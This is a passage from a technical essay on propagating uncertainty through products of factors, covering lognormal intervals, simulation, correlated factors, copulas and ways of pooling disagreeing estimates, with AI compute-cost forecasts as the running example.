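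Limits on a factor's possible values matter less. A lognormal with a median of 10 and an 80% interval from 2 to 50 gives a 3% chance of a factor below 1, which would mean the capability needed more compute than before. The least compute needed can't rise, because the old methods are still available, but removing those outcomes only raises the median from 10× to 10.5×. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run that starts at 40% can gain at most 2.5×. A lognormal fitted to the plausible range for utilisation, 0.75× to 1.5×, has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding that limit.

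Extreme outcomes can also be more common than a lognormal implies. Smart (2020) found this in *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk* by comparing the lognormal with data on cost growth.

### From an interval to a spread

The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.282 standard deviations above the middle, and the 10th percentile is the same distance below it. An 80% interval therefore spans 2.563 standard deviations. For a lognormal factor $i$ with an 80% interval from $L_i$ to $H_i$, the log standard deviation and the median are

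$$\sigma_i = \frac{\ln(H_i/L_i)}{2.563}, \qquad m_i = \sqrt{L_i H_i}.$$

Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. The log medians add, and if the factors are independent, so do the variances (the squares of the standard deviations):

$$\ln m = \sum_i \ln m_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$

The product is also lognormal. Its median is $m$, and its 10th and 90th percentiles are $m e^{-1.282\sigma}$ and $m e^{1.282\sigma}$. Slob (1994) pointed out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that risk analysts could do these calculations on a desk calculator instead of running simulations. *Independent* means that learning one factor would not change the estimate of another. If the factors tend to move together, the variance needs an extra term.

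The interval's confidence level and its symmetry in ratio terms are both worth checking before using the formula. A 95% interval spans 3.920 standard deviations and a 90% interval spans 3.290, so dividing a 95% interval by 2.563, the figure for an 80% interval, would overstate the spread by about half. Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 fits a lognormal centred on its best guess of 10, because the square root of 2 × 50 is 10. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues is 2.7×, but its 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3× has a midpoint of 3.4× in ratio terms, so a lognormal built from the endpoints alone would shift their estimate upwards.

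The conversion also works in reverse, to check a published model. In 2023, Epoch AI released an interactive model for forecasting when AI will transform the economy. One input is the largest share of world output that anyone might spend on a training run, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. The formula gives a log standard deviation of 1.82, which matches the model's appendix. For the yearly rate of software progress, however, the appendix has a normal distribution with an 80% interval from 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude, while the main text has 0.244 to 0.775. According to the model's list of updates, the narrower range came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, which the organisation later replaced with a published estimate.

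### Three factors, each within a factor of two

Oil geologists have long had the same problem, because they estimate the oil in a prospect by multiplying its area, the thickness of the oil-bearing rock and the fraction they can recover. Rose (2013), in *Uncertainties impacting reserves, revenue, and costs*, thinks the best they can realistically do before drilling is to estimate each factor at between half and twice its true value 80% of the time.

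Each factor then has an 80% interval of ×/÷2, so $H/L = 4$ and $\sigma_i = \ln 4/2.563 = 0.541$. The three variances add up to 0.878, so the log standard deviation of the product is 0.937. The 80% interval for the product is ×/÷$e^{1.282 \times 0.937}$, or ×/÷3.3. Multiplying the endpoints instead would give ×/÷8.

The formula simplifies when all the factors have the same spread. The logarithm of the spread grows with the square root of the number of factors, so three factors give $2^{\sqrt{3}} = 3.3$. Multiplying endpoints makes it grow with the number itself, and the error soon becomes enormous:

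| Factors, each ×/÷2 | True 80% interval | Endpoints multiplied | Percentile of the upper endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×/÷2 | ×/÷2 | 90th |
| 2 | ×/÷2.7 | ×/÷4 | 96.5th |
| 3 | ×/÷3.3 | ×/÷8 | 98.7th |
| 5 | ×/÷4.7 | ×/÷32 | 99.8th |
| 10 | ×/÷9.0 | ×/÷1,024 | 99.997th |

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes the same effect in safety assessments, where an assessor who uses a cautious value for every input gets a total far more cautious than any of them. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, gives an example with wider ranges, in which three factors each have a 95th percentile 100 times their 5th. Multiplying the endpoints gives a ratio of a million for the product, but the true ratio is about 2,900.

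Rose also puts the product of three 90th percentiles at the 98.7th percentile. For two factors he gives the 92.7th, which looks like a mistake, since the formula gives the 96.5th. These calculations assume that the factors have equal spreads. If one factor is much more uncertain than the others, it determines most of the product's range, and multiplying endpoints introduces little error.

Rose's suggested ranges for the total are an informal test of the formula. For wells in a known field, he expects errors of 0.8× to 1.25× in each factor. The formula then gives 0.68× to 1.47× for the total, close to his 0.67× to 1.5×. For unexplored prospects he suggests 0.2× to 5×, which is wider than the 0.3× to 3.3× the formula gives for three independent factors. He may be allowing for the overconfidence he warns about elsewhere, or the errors may not be independent.

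### A one-year dollar forecast

This example uses Epoch AI's judgement of 10× a year for software, which is based on the records of past models. For hardware price-performance, it uses an illustrative 80% interval of 1.2× to 1.5× a year, which roughly covers the historical rate of 1.3× and the more recent 1.49×. It assumes that utilisation stays constant.

| | 80% interval | Median | Log standard deviation | Variance | Share of variance |
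|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2× to 50× | 10× | 1.256 | 1.577 | 99.5% |
| Hardware | 1.2× to 1.5× | 1.34× | 0.087 | 0.008 | 0.5% |
| Dollar reduction | 2.7× to 67× | 13.4× | 1.259 | 1.585 | 100% |

The cost of the capability therefore falls about 13× in a year, with an 80% interval from 2.7× to 67×. Multiplying the endpoints of the factors' intervals would give 2.4× to 75×, which is only slightly too wide because nearly all the uncertainty comes from one factor.

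Hardware raises the median by a third but adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. On a log scale, the software interval is about 14 times as wide as the hardware interval, so its variance, which grows with the square of the width, is about 208 times as large. Knowing next year's hardware factor exactly would shrink the spread around the median only from ×/÷5.02 to ×/÷5.00. Halving the software interval on the log scale, to between 4.5× and 22×, would help far more, narrowing the dollar forecast to between 6× and 30×.

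That conclusion also holds with a wider hardware interval. Rental prices rose sharply in early 2026, so someone who rents chips might prefer a range from 0.8× to 2×, which allows for the possibility that a dollar will buy less compute next year than it does now. Hardware would then account for 7.5% of the variance, and the forecast would be 13× with an interval from 2.4× to 67×. If we instead added utilisation to the original example, with a range from 0.75× to 1.5×, it would account for about 4% of the variance and raise the top of the forecast interval to 74×.

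### Simulating the product

When the factors aren't lognormal, a forecaster can use *Monte Carlo* simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. For the one-year example, the program is:

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    z1, z2 = two independent standard normal draws
    software = 10 * exp(1.256 * z1)
    hardware = 1.342 * exp(0.087 * z2)
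    save software * hardware
sort the saved values
print the 10,000th, 50,000th and 90,000th
```

The three printed numbers are close to 2.7, 13.4 and 67. The random error in the last number is typically under 1% with 100,000 draws, but would be about 7% with 1,000.

The forecaster can then change each line to fit their beliefs. To include the breakthrough described earlier, the program multiplies the software factor by ten in a random fifth of the draws. To rule out software factors below 1, it draws again whenever one appears. Epoch AI's model similarly restricts some inputs to a set range, and it makes the total software gain level off as it approaches an uncertain upper limit.

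Simulation also handles costs that add instead of multiplying. Suppose that 10% of a project's budget pays for staff whose cost doesn't fall. The total cost then can't fall by more than 10×, however cheap compute becomes. If the compute cost falls by the median of 13.4×, the project becomes only 6× cheaper. With a fixed staff share, a forecaster can convert each percentile of the fall in compute cost into a fall in total cost by hand. If the share is uncertain too, simulation is easier.

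When factors aren't lognormal, the product of their medians can differ from the median of their product. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which considers why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations, gives an example where the difference is large. In its simplified example, the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints, which are all 0.1, gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 stars with intelligent life, and the probability of finding none would be only $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$.

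When Sandberg and colleagues simulated the nine factors, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs. Each factor has a long tail towards zero on the log scale, so one or two very small values can make the product tiny. The median of the product is about one in 11 billion, which is one eleventh of the product of the nine medians. The formula for lognormals would not have shown this difference, because it treats each factor as symmetric on the log scale.

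### Why the median is the safer summary

The average of a reduction factor is easy to misread because it differs from the reduction in average compute. Suppose the compute needed is equally likely to fall 2× or 50×. The average reduction factor is 26×. But the compute remaining is either 50% or 2% of the original, and its average, which is equally correct, is 26%, a reduction of only 3.8×.

The same thing happens with a lognormal. Write the reduction as $R = m e^{\sigma Z}$, where $m$ is the median and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The mean of $R$ is $m$ times the mean of $e^{\sigma Z}$, which is

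$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\sigma Z}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{\sigma z - z^2/2}\, dz = e^{\sigma^2/2} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(z-\sigma)^2/2}\, dz = e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

The second step uses $\sigma z - z^2/2 = \sigma^2/2 - (z-\sigma)^2/2$. The last integral is the total area under a normal curve centred on $\sigma$, so it equals 1.

The remaining cost, as a share of the original, is $1/R = \frac{1}{m} e^{-\sigma Z}$. Since $-Z$ has the same distribution as $Z$, its mean contains the same term:

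$$\mathbb{E}[R] = m\, e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[1/R] = \frac{1}{m}\, e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

In the one-year example, $\sigma^2$ is 1.585 and $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is 2.21. The mean reduction is 13.4 × 2.21, or about 30×. The mean remaining compute is 2.21/13.4, or about 16% of the original, which is a reduction of only 6×. The same distribution therefore supports both a forecast that compute will fall 30× on average and a forecast that it will fall to a sixth on average. The median avoids this problem because a median reduction of 13.4× is equivalent to a median remaining compute of 1/13.4, or 7.5%.

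The mean reduction also depends heavily on unlikely outcomes. About 74% of the distribution lies below 30×, and the top tenth of outcomes, those above 67×, contribute almost half of the mean. Greater uncertainty also raises the mean. If a forecaster widened the software interval from 2×–50× to 1×–100× and kept the median at 10×, the mean software reduction would rise from 22× to 50×, even without any evidence of faster progress.

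In an extreme case, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy repeatedly, each time picking a published value at random for each factor and multiplying the values. The estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100.

The mean is also harder to estimate by simulation than the median. *Random multiplicative processes* explains that rare events determine the average of a product, so simulated averages fluctuate until a run includes enough of those events. This hardly matters in the one-year example, where 10,000 draws give the mean to within about 2%. With a log standard deviation of 3, reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 800,000 draws for the mean but only about 1,400 for the median.

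Still, some decisions call for a mean. Rose recommends it for oil reserves, which can be summed across fields. Costs can be summed too, so a buyer who wants to know the average bill needs the mean remaining cost. For a training run that costs $1 million today, the median forecast for next year is about $75,000, but the mean over all possible outcomes is about $165,000, so a budget based on the median would cover less than half the mean cost.

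## What changes when the factors are correlated?

Adding the variances of the factors' logarithms gives the right spread only if the factors are independent. If the factors tend to be high together, extreme totals are more common than that sum implies. If one tends to be high when another is low, they partly cancel. The *correlation* $\rho$ measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, and independent factors have a correlation of 0. Writing $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between the logarithms of factors $i$ and $j$, the variance of the total's logarithm is

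$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

In the earlier example of three factors, each with an 80% interval of ×/÷2, independence gave a total of ×/÷3.3. If every pair has the same correlation, the sum becomes $3\sigma_i^2(1+2\rho)$, and the total's interval is ×/÷$2^{\sqrt{3(1+2\rho)}}$:

| Correlation between each pair | 80% interval for the total |
|---|---|
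| −0.5 | No spread |
| −0.25 | ×/÷2.3 |
| 0 | ×/÷3.3 |
| 0.25 | ×/÷4.4 |
| 0.5 | ×/÷5.5 |
| 0.75 | ×/÷6.7 |
| 1 | ×/÷8 |

At a correlation of 1, all three factors reach their high ends together, so multiplying the endpoints gives the correct interval. At −0.5, the three logarithms always add up to the same number, so the forecaster knows the total exactly and is uncertain only about how much each factor contributes. Three factors can't all have pairwise correlations below −0.5, because the variance of their sum would be negative.

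Correlation matters less when one factor is far more uncertain than the others. In the one-year dollar forecast, software had an 80% interval of 2× to 50× and hardware had one of 1.2× to 1.5×, or 0.8× to 2× for someone exposed to rental prices:

| Correlation | Dollar reduction, hardware 1.2× to 1.5× | Dollar reduction, hardware 0.8× to 2× |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.8× to 64× | 3.0× to 53× |
| 0 | 2.7× to 67× | 2.4× to 67× |
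| 0.5 | 2.5× to 71× | 1.9× to 83× |
| 1 | 2.4× to 75× | 1.6× to 100× |

With the narrow hardware range, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only 7% of the total variance, though this is about 14 times as much as hardware's own uncertainty adds. This fits earlier work cited in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999). That work found that analysts can ignore correlations that are weak or involve inputs with little uncertainty or little influence on the result.

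### Do hardware and software speed up together?

There are good arguments for a positive correlation. Cheaper computation lets researchers run more experiments, which may lead to better algorithms, and investors who expect a lot from AI fund both chip design and AI research.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the first argument into a model. Let $A$ be the software reduction factor since a base date and $E$ the compute that researchers use for experiments. The model assumes that

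$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth rate of } E.$$

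Halving the growth of experimental compute would therefore halve the rate of software progress. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Using the model, Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that with this slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if past trends continued.

Their figures also give a rough estimate of the correlation. They put algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the length of task its models could complete, which doubled every seven months (about 3.3× a year). The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is then close to 1, so if spending doesn't change, a hardware factor 10% above expectations eventually raises the software factor by about 10% too. But the software factor is uncertain by ×/÷5, mostly for reasons unrelated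 to chip prices. The implied correlation is only about 0.07 with the narrow hardware range. It rises to about 0.3 with the wide range, and the dollar forecast becomes 2.1× to 77×.

Even that may be too high, because the model treats experimental compute as the only input to research, an assumption Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. That assumption rules out AI systems speeding up AI research without more chips, and the link to compute weakens if human researchers are a separate input.

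Other mechanisms push the correlation below zero. If chips stop getting cheaper, laboratories have more reason to look for savings in software. A surge of investment can also pay for more research while making chips scarce, as in early 2026, when rents for existing chips rose. Software progress then speeds up while a dollar buys less compute.

Past data can't easily settle the sign of the correlation. Whitfill and colleagues start from the observation that compute and AI capability both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and a period without a slowdown provides little evidence of how one would affect software. They test whether capability rises steadily with training compute within two families of models, but this is a different part of the theory. Even with ten years of perfect yearly measurements, an estimated correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.63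 to 0.63.

A forecaster could reasonably start from zero and check how the answer changes at −0.3 and 0.3.

### When one estimate comes from dividing by another

Even if two factors are independent, the errors in their estimates are linked when a researcher measures a total, estimates one factor and attributes the rest to the other. *The Price of Progress* does this for the price of running language models. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6× a year for openly available models (90% interval 2.2× to 9.6×). Dividing by hardware progress leaves a software factor of 3.2× (interval 1.5× to 6.8×).

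Let $P$ be the measured price fall, $\hat h$ the estimated hardware factor and $\hat s$ the resulting software factor. Then

$$\ln \hat s = \ln P - \ln \hat h.$$

If $\hat h$ is too high, $\hat s$ is too low by the same factor. Their product is still $P$, so the hardware error cancels.

The published figures may contain an error of this kind. *The Price of Progress* describes hardware costs as falling 30% a year, so it multiplies each price factor by 0.7. But the title of the analysis it cites describes performance per dollar as *improving* by around 30, presumably per cent, which would mean costs fall by only 23%. Using that figure would raise the software factor from 3.2× to 3.5×. A price forecast would stay at 4.6× a year either way, as long as the forecaster restored the same hardware factor that the researchers had removed.

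The study also multiplies both ends of the interval by 0.7, which treats the hardware factor as exactly known. Suppose instead that its 80% interval is ×/÷1.4, or about 1.0× to 2.0×. With $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_h$ for the log standard deviations of the price fall and the hardware factor, the variances are as follows:

| Quantity | Variance of its logarithm | Value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
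| Software factor | $\sigma_P^2+\sigma_h^2$ | 3.2× | 1.7× to 6.3× |
| Price fall, errors linked | $\sigma_P^2$ | 4.6× | 2.6× to 8.2× |
| Price fall, factors drawn independently | $\sigma_P^2+2\sigma_h^2$ | 4.6× | 2.2× to 9.7× |

Independent draws count the hardware uncertainty twice, although it should cancel. In this example they overstate the variance of the total by 68%. The correct correlation between the two estimates is

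$$\rho = -\frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_h^2}} \approx -0.5.$$

The reproduction of GPT-2 has the same structure. The two possible splits are 27× for software and 3.5× for utilisation, or 44× and 2.1×, and the total is about 590× with either split. A simulation that drew software and utilisation independently from those ranges would produce totals from about 360× to 970×.

The errors cancel in a forecast only if hardware keeps improving at its true past rate, whatever that was. In that case, the forecaster can extend the price trend directly without splitting it. If the forecaster expects hardware to improve faster or more slowly than before, the uncertainty about that change adds to the total. If the forecaster takes the future hardware rate from a source unrelated to the past rate, such as a chipmaker's plans, the errors are independent and nothing cancels. A forecast of FLOP alone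 also gets no benefit, because it has no hardware factor to multiply by.

Linked errors are also different from double counting, which makes the central estimate of the total wrong as well as its spread.

### Putting dependence into a simulation

The most transparent method is to name the cause. A program draws one random number for the state of AI investment, say, and lets it affect both factors before adding each factor's separate uncertainty:

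$$\ln S = \mu_S + a_S F + e_S, \qquad \ln H = \mu_H + a_H F + e_H.$$

Here $S$ and $H$ are the software and hardware factors, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_H$ are their log medians, $F$ is the common cause (a standard normal draw), and $e_S$ and $e_H$ are independent of $F$ and of each other. The correlation between the logarithms is $a_S a_H/(\sigma_S\sigma_H)$. As an invented example, suppose an investment boom one standard deviation above normal multiplies software progress by 1.5 and causes shortages that cut the compute a dollar buys by a factor of 1.2. With the wide hardware range, the correlation is then −0.16. Guesses about causes like these are easier to debate than a guess at the correlation alone.

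If no single cause stands out, the forecaster can specify the correlation directly, but the ordinary correlation coefficient works badly on the raw factors. If software and hardware in the one-year example rose and fell in perfect step, the correlation between the raw multipliers would be only 0.68, and if they moved in exactly opposite directions, it would be −0.61. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2010) describes linear correlation as a natural measure for risks with normal or related distributions, but argues that risk managers need to look beyond it. Taking logarithms solves the problem for lognormal factors, because their logarithms are normal.

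*Rank correlation* works for factors with any distribution. It replaces each value with its rank, or position in order of size, so taking logarithms makes no difference. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version is $\tau = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance that, of two random cases, the one with the higher hardware factor also has the higher software factor.

The forecaster can therefore ask an expert, "Of two years picked at random, hardware improved more in the first. How likely is it that software did too?" An answer of 60% means $\tau = 0.2$. Clemen and Reilly tested this question and two others on 58 business students, who estimated the correlations between pairs of stock-market returns. All three methods had an average error of about 0.25, and the students underestimated the two strongest relationships. An error of that size around a correlation of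 0.5 would move the three-factor total from ×/÷5.5 to between ×/÷4.4 and ×/÷6.7. The question is also harder to apply to a unique event, such as the automation of AI research, than to repeated ones.

### Copulas

A rank correlation doesn't fully determine how two factors vary together. A *copula* does. It is the joint distribution of the factors' percentiles, separated from the distributions of the factors themselves. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, guarantees that any joint distribution splits up in this way. For two factors with cumulative distributions $F_S$ and $F_H$,

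$$\Pr(S \le s,\ H \le h) = C\big(F_S(s),\,F_H(h)\big),$$

where $C$ is the copula. The forecaster can therefore choose the two distributions first and the dependence afterwards.

The *Gaussian copula* takes its dependence from the normal distribution. To use it, a program draws correlated normal values, converts them to percentiles, and looks up those percentiles in each factor's own distribution. The *Student-t copula* adds a step in which it divides both normal values by the same random number:

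```
repeat 100,000 times:
    z1, z2 = two independent standard normal draws
    y1 = z1
    y2 = r * z1 + sqrt(1 - r^2) * z2
    if using the Student-t copula:
        w = sqrt(mean of v squared standard normal draws)
        y1, y2 = y1 / w, y2 / w
    u1, u2 = percentiles of y1, y2 (normal or Student-t with v)
    software = value at percentile u1 of its distribution
    hardware = value at percentile u2 of its distribution
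    save software * hardware
```

We calculate $r$ from the rank correlation. For Kendall's $\tau$, $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$ with either copula, so a $\tau$ of 0.2 gives an $r$ of 0.31. For Spearman's $\rho_S$, $r = 2\sin(\pi\rho_S/6)$ with the Gaussian copula. The shared division matters more when $v$, the degrees of freedom, is smaller, so the Student-t copula differs more from the Gaussian.

If both factors are lognormal, the Gaussian copula gives exactly the same answer as the variance formula. It is useful when a factor has a different distribution, as in the earlier software example with a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough.

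Clemen and Reilly use the Gaussian copula in an invented case about an airline owner deciding whether to buy a plane. With the assumed correlations, the standard deviation of the profit is about $20,200. Treating ticket price, hours flown, occupancy and operating cost as independent raises it to $23,600, while the average profit hardly changes. Some of the assumed correlations make gains and losses offset each other (for example, a higher price goes with fewer hours flown). On balance the correlations reduce the risk, so assuming independence makes the investment look riskier than it is.

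A forecaster who already has separate lists of simulated values can add dependence without drawing them again. Iman and Conover described a method for this in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980) and later published it as *A distribution-free approach to inducing rank correlation among input variables* (1982). They build a table of scores with the desired correlation, using one column for each factor, then reorder each factor's simulated values to match the ranking in its column. Only the pairing changes, so every factor keeps its original distribution. For a target rank correlation of 0.75, their example with 15 draws produced 0.70, and repeated trials with 100 draws averaged 0.743.

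### Extremes that arrive together

Two simulations can use the same distributions and the same rank correlation and still give different estimates of extreme outcomes. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, compared the Iman and Conover method with copula-based alternatives and found that the choice of method can substantially affect the results.

The two copulas differ most in the tails. *Tail dependence* is the probability that one factor is above a high percentile given that the other is, in the limit as that percentile approaches 100. In the Gaussian copula this limit is zero for any correlation below 1, so the most extreme values occur almost independently. It stays above zero in the Student-t copula because a very small $w$ makes both values extreme in the same draw.

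For $r = 0.5$ and three degrees of freedom, a simulation of 100,000 draws would contain roughly these numbers of joint extremes:

| Dependence | Draws with both factors in their top 1% | Chance that one is in its top 1% if the other is |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| Gaussian copula | 130 | 13% |
| Student-t copula | 330 | 33% |

Both copulas have a Kendall's $\tau$ of one third, so a rank correlation can't distinguish them. As the cut-off rises further, the last figure for the Student-t copula settles at 31%. It would settle at 12% even with $r = 0$, when the factors are uncorrelated.

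For AI, the Student-t copula allows for a shock large enough to affect every factor. A war that stopped the production of advanced chips would raise hardware prices and reduce the number of experiments researchers could run. AI systems that took over much of research and engineering might speed up progress in both chip design and algorithms. Nobody has enough data on such events to estimate $v$. Another drawback is that the copula also makes it more common for one factor to be extremely high while the other is extremely low. The choice of copula usually matters little for an 80% interval, but a forecaster who reports a 99th percentile should give results from both versions.

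### Limits that hold for any dependence

However the factors depend on each other, the log standard deviation of the total is at most the sum of the factors' log standard deviations, and it reaches that sum only with perfect positive correlation. Perfect correlation is not the worst case for every percentile, though many people infer that from this bound.

Suppose two factors each have twenty equally likely values, of which the top two are 4 and 8. Perfect correlation pairs 4 with 4 and 8 with 8, so the top tenth of products are 16 and 64. If 4 is instead paired with 8 and 8 with 4, both products are 32. The logarithms of the products then have a smaller variance, but the level that a tenth of outcomes reach doubles from 16 to 32, because the two 8s are now in separate outcomes.

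The 90th percentile of the product has an upper limit, however the two factors are correlated. The product can exceed $s \times h$ only if software exceeds $s$ or hardware exceeds $h$, so the probability that it does is at most the sum of those two probabilities. If each factor has an uncertainty of ×/÷2, each has a 5% chance of exceeding 2.43 times its median. The product then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding 2.43 × 2.43, or 5.9, times the product of their medians. The 90th percentile reaches this limit when, within the top tenth of each factor, the highest software values occur with the lowest hardware values and vice versa. It is 4 times the product of the medians if the factors are perfectly correlated and 2.7 times if they are independent.

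In the one-year dollar forecast with the narrow hardware range, software has a 9.6% chance of exceeding 51.5× and hardware a 0.4% chance of exceeding 1.69×. The cost can fall by more than 87× only if at least one of them does so, which has at most a 10% chance, and no other split of the 10% gives a lower limit. By the same argument, the 10th percentile can't be below 2.1×. With perfect correlation, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2.4× and 75×. Reaching either outer limit would require hardware's most extreme years to coincide with software years that are only just in the top or bottom tenth, and no known mechanism would produce that pattern.

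## How should estimates that disagree be pooled?

The calculations so far started from one distribution for each factor. For software progress, a forecaster has many published estimates and must combine them into one distribution before multiplying. In *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the methods statisticians had proposed for pooling expert opinions. The choice of method can change the answer a great deal.

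Suppose, with invented numbers, that one study estimates an annual factor of 3×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 4.5×, and a second estimates 10×, with an 80% interval from 6.7× to 15×. Each draw from a *mixture* (also called a linear pool) comes from one of the two studies' distributions, chosen with equal probability. The mixture has peaks near 3× and 10×, and its 80% interval runs from 2.3× to 13×. It puts only a 9% probability on the gap between 4.5× and 6.7×, which is unlikely under both studies' distributions.

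*Quantile averaging* instead averages the two 10th percentiles, the two medians and so on. If the forecaster averages the logarithms, the median is 5.5× and the interval is 3.7× to 8.2×. This distribution has a single peak in the gap and puts 47% of its probability there.

In symbols, let source $i$ have weight $w_i$, cumulative distribution $F_i$ and percentile function $Q_i$. The mixture averages probabilities at each value, and quantile averaging averages values at each percentile:

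$$F_{\text{mix}}(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x), \qquad Q_{\text{avg}}(p) = \sum_i w_i Q_i(p).$$

Both have the same mean, $\bar\mu = \sum_i w_i\mu_i$, but the variance of the mixture has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2 + \sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2.$$

Quantile averaging leaves out the second part, which measures how far apart the sources are. As Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, the pooled interval has the average width of the sources' intervals, however much the sources disagree. If the second study in the example had found 1,000× instead of 10×, with the same relative uncertainty, the pooled interval would have moved up but been no wider in ratio terms.

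### Noise or rival explanations

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) argues that the choice between quantile averaging and a mixture should depend on why the sources disagree. Quantile averaging suits sources that are noisy estimates of the same distribution, because their high and low errors cancel. If the sources instead describe different ways the world might be, only some of which can be right, a mixture is more suitable.

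They tested this on simulated epidemics, using four models that assumed different transmission rates. In one version the models also disagreed about whether immunity wears off, which affects whether the disease dies out or persists. Quantile averaging then predicted a cluster of outcomes between those two, and the mixture scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes for total cases. For the height of the first wave, which hardly depends on whether immunity wears off, quantile averaging scored better 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' assumptions.

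Results from real forecasts conflict. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) found that quantile averaging beat the mixture on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Cooke found the opposite in 49 studies in which experts answered questions with known answers from their own fields. He tested whether the answers fell within each pool's ranges about as often as they should. At the 5% significance level, quantile averaging failed in 28 studies and an equal-weight mixture in two.

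Overconfidence may explain part of the conflict. Only 26% of Cooke's 530 experts passed the same test individually. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that a mixture is too wide if each source's interval has the right width, but that the extra width can help if the sources are overconfident. Most published intervals for software progress leave out errors in the method, so they are probably too narrow, which favours the mixture.

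The result of quantile averaging also depends on the unit. Averaging halving times can give a very different forecast from averaging rates, as the next example shows. A mixture gives the same forecast whether the sources report annual factors or halving times.

### Four estimates in one lognormal

Tadepalli, whose model asks whether AI research could accelerate itself, needs the rate at which AI systems get cheaper to run on a fixed set of tasks. He measures it as the natural logarithm of the annual factor. His pool has four sources:

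| Source | Rate per year | Annual factor | Weight | Log standard deviation of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models, net of hardware | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| Pre-training compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 | 0.29 |
| Scale-independent gains in language models | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 | 0.29 (borrowed) |
| Training compute for image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 | 0.47 |

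The last column follows from each source's published interval. The study behind the third row gives no interval, so Tadepalli uses the spread from the second. Writing $\hat g_i$ for the rates and $s_i$ for the log standard deviations, his pooled rate $g$ is lognormal:

$$\ln g \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\ln \sum_i w_i\hat g_i,\ \big(\sum_i w_i s_i\big)^2\Big).$$

The weighted averages are 0.92 for the rates and 0.40 for the log standard deviations. This gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02, or annual factors of 1.5× to 7.5×.

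Tadepalli calls this a linear pool, but the formula averages the widths of the sources and has no term for the distance between them. In a mixture of the same four sources, that distance accounts for 84% of the variance of the logarithm of the rate. His distribution has a 2.5% chance of a rate below 0.42 and a 2.5% chance of a rate above 2.02. In the mixture, those chances are about 18% and 6.6%. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the source at 0.09, which has a weight of one sixth.

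His formula is closely related to quantile averaging, which gives a range from 0.40 to 2.12 if the forecaster averages rates. Averaging the four halving times instead gives 22 months, or 1.5× a year, because the halving time of almost eight years (a rate of 0.09) dominates the average.

Tadepalli explains his choice by comparing it with a log-linear pool, which gives more weight to precise sources. He does not want the third source's precision to affect the weights, because that precision is borrowed. This is a good reason to avoid a log-linear pool, but a mixture also keeps the weights he chose and preserves the disagreement between the sources.

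### Weighting by precision

A *log-linear pool* multiplies the sources' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. If each source is lognormal, so is the pool. Its median and log standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$\ln m = \frac{\sum_i (w_i/s_i^2)\ln \hat g_i}{\sum_i w_i/s_i^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i^2}.$$

For Tadepalli's sources, this formula raises the third source's effective weight from 17% to 27% and lowers the effective weight of running prices from 50% to 35%. The median falls to 0.54, which none of the sources supports. It is six times the third source's estimate, and under the second source, a rate that low has only a 2% chance.

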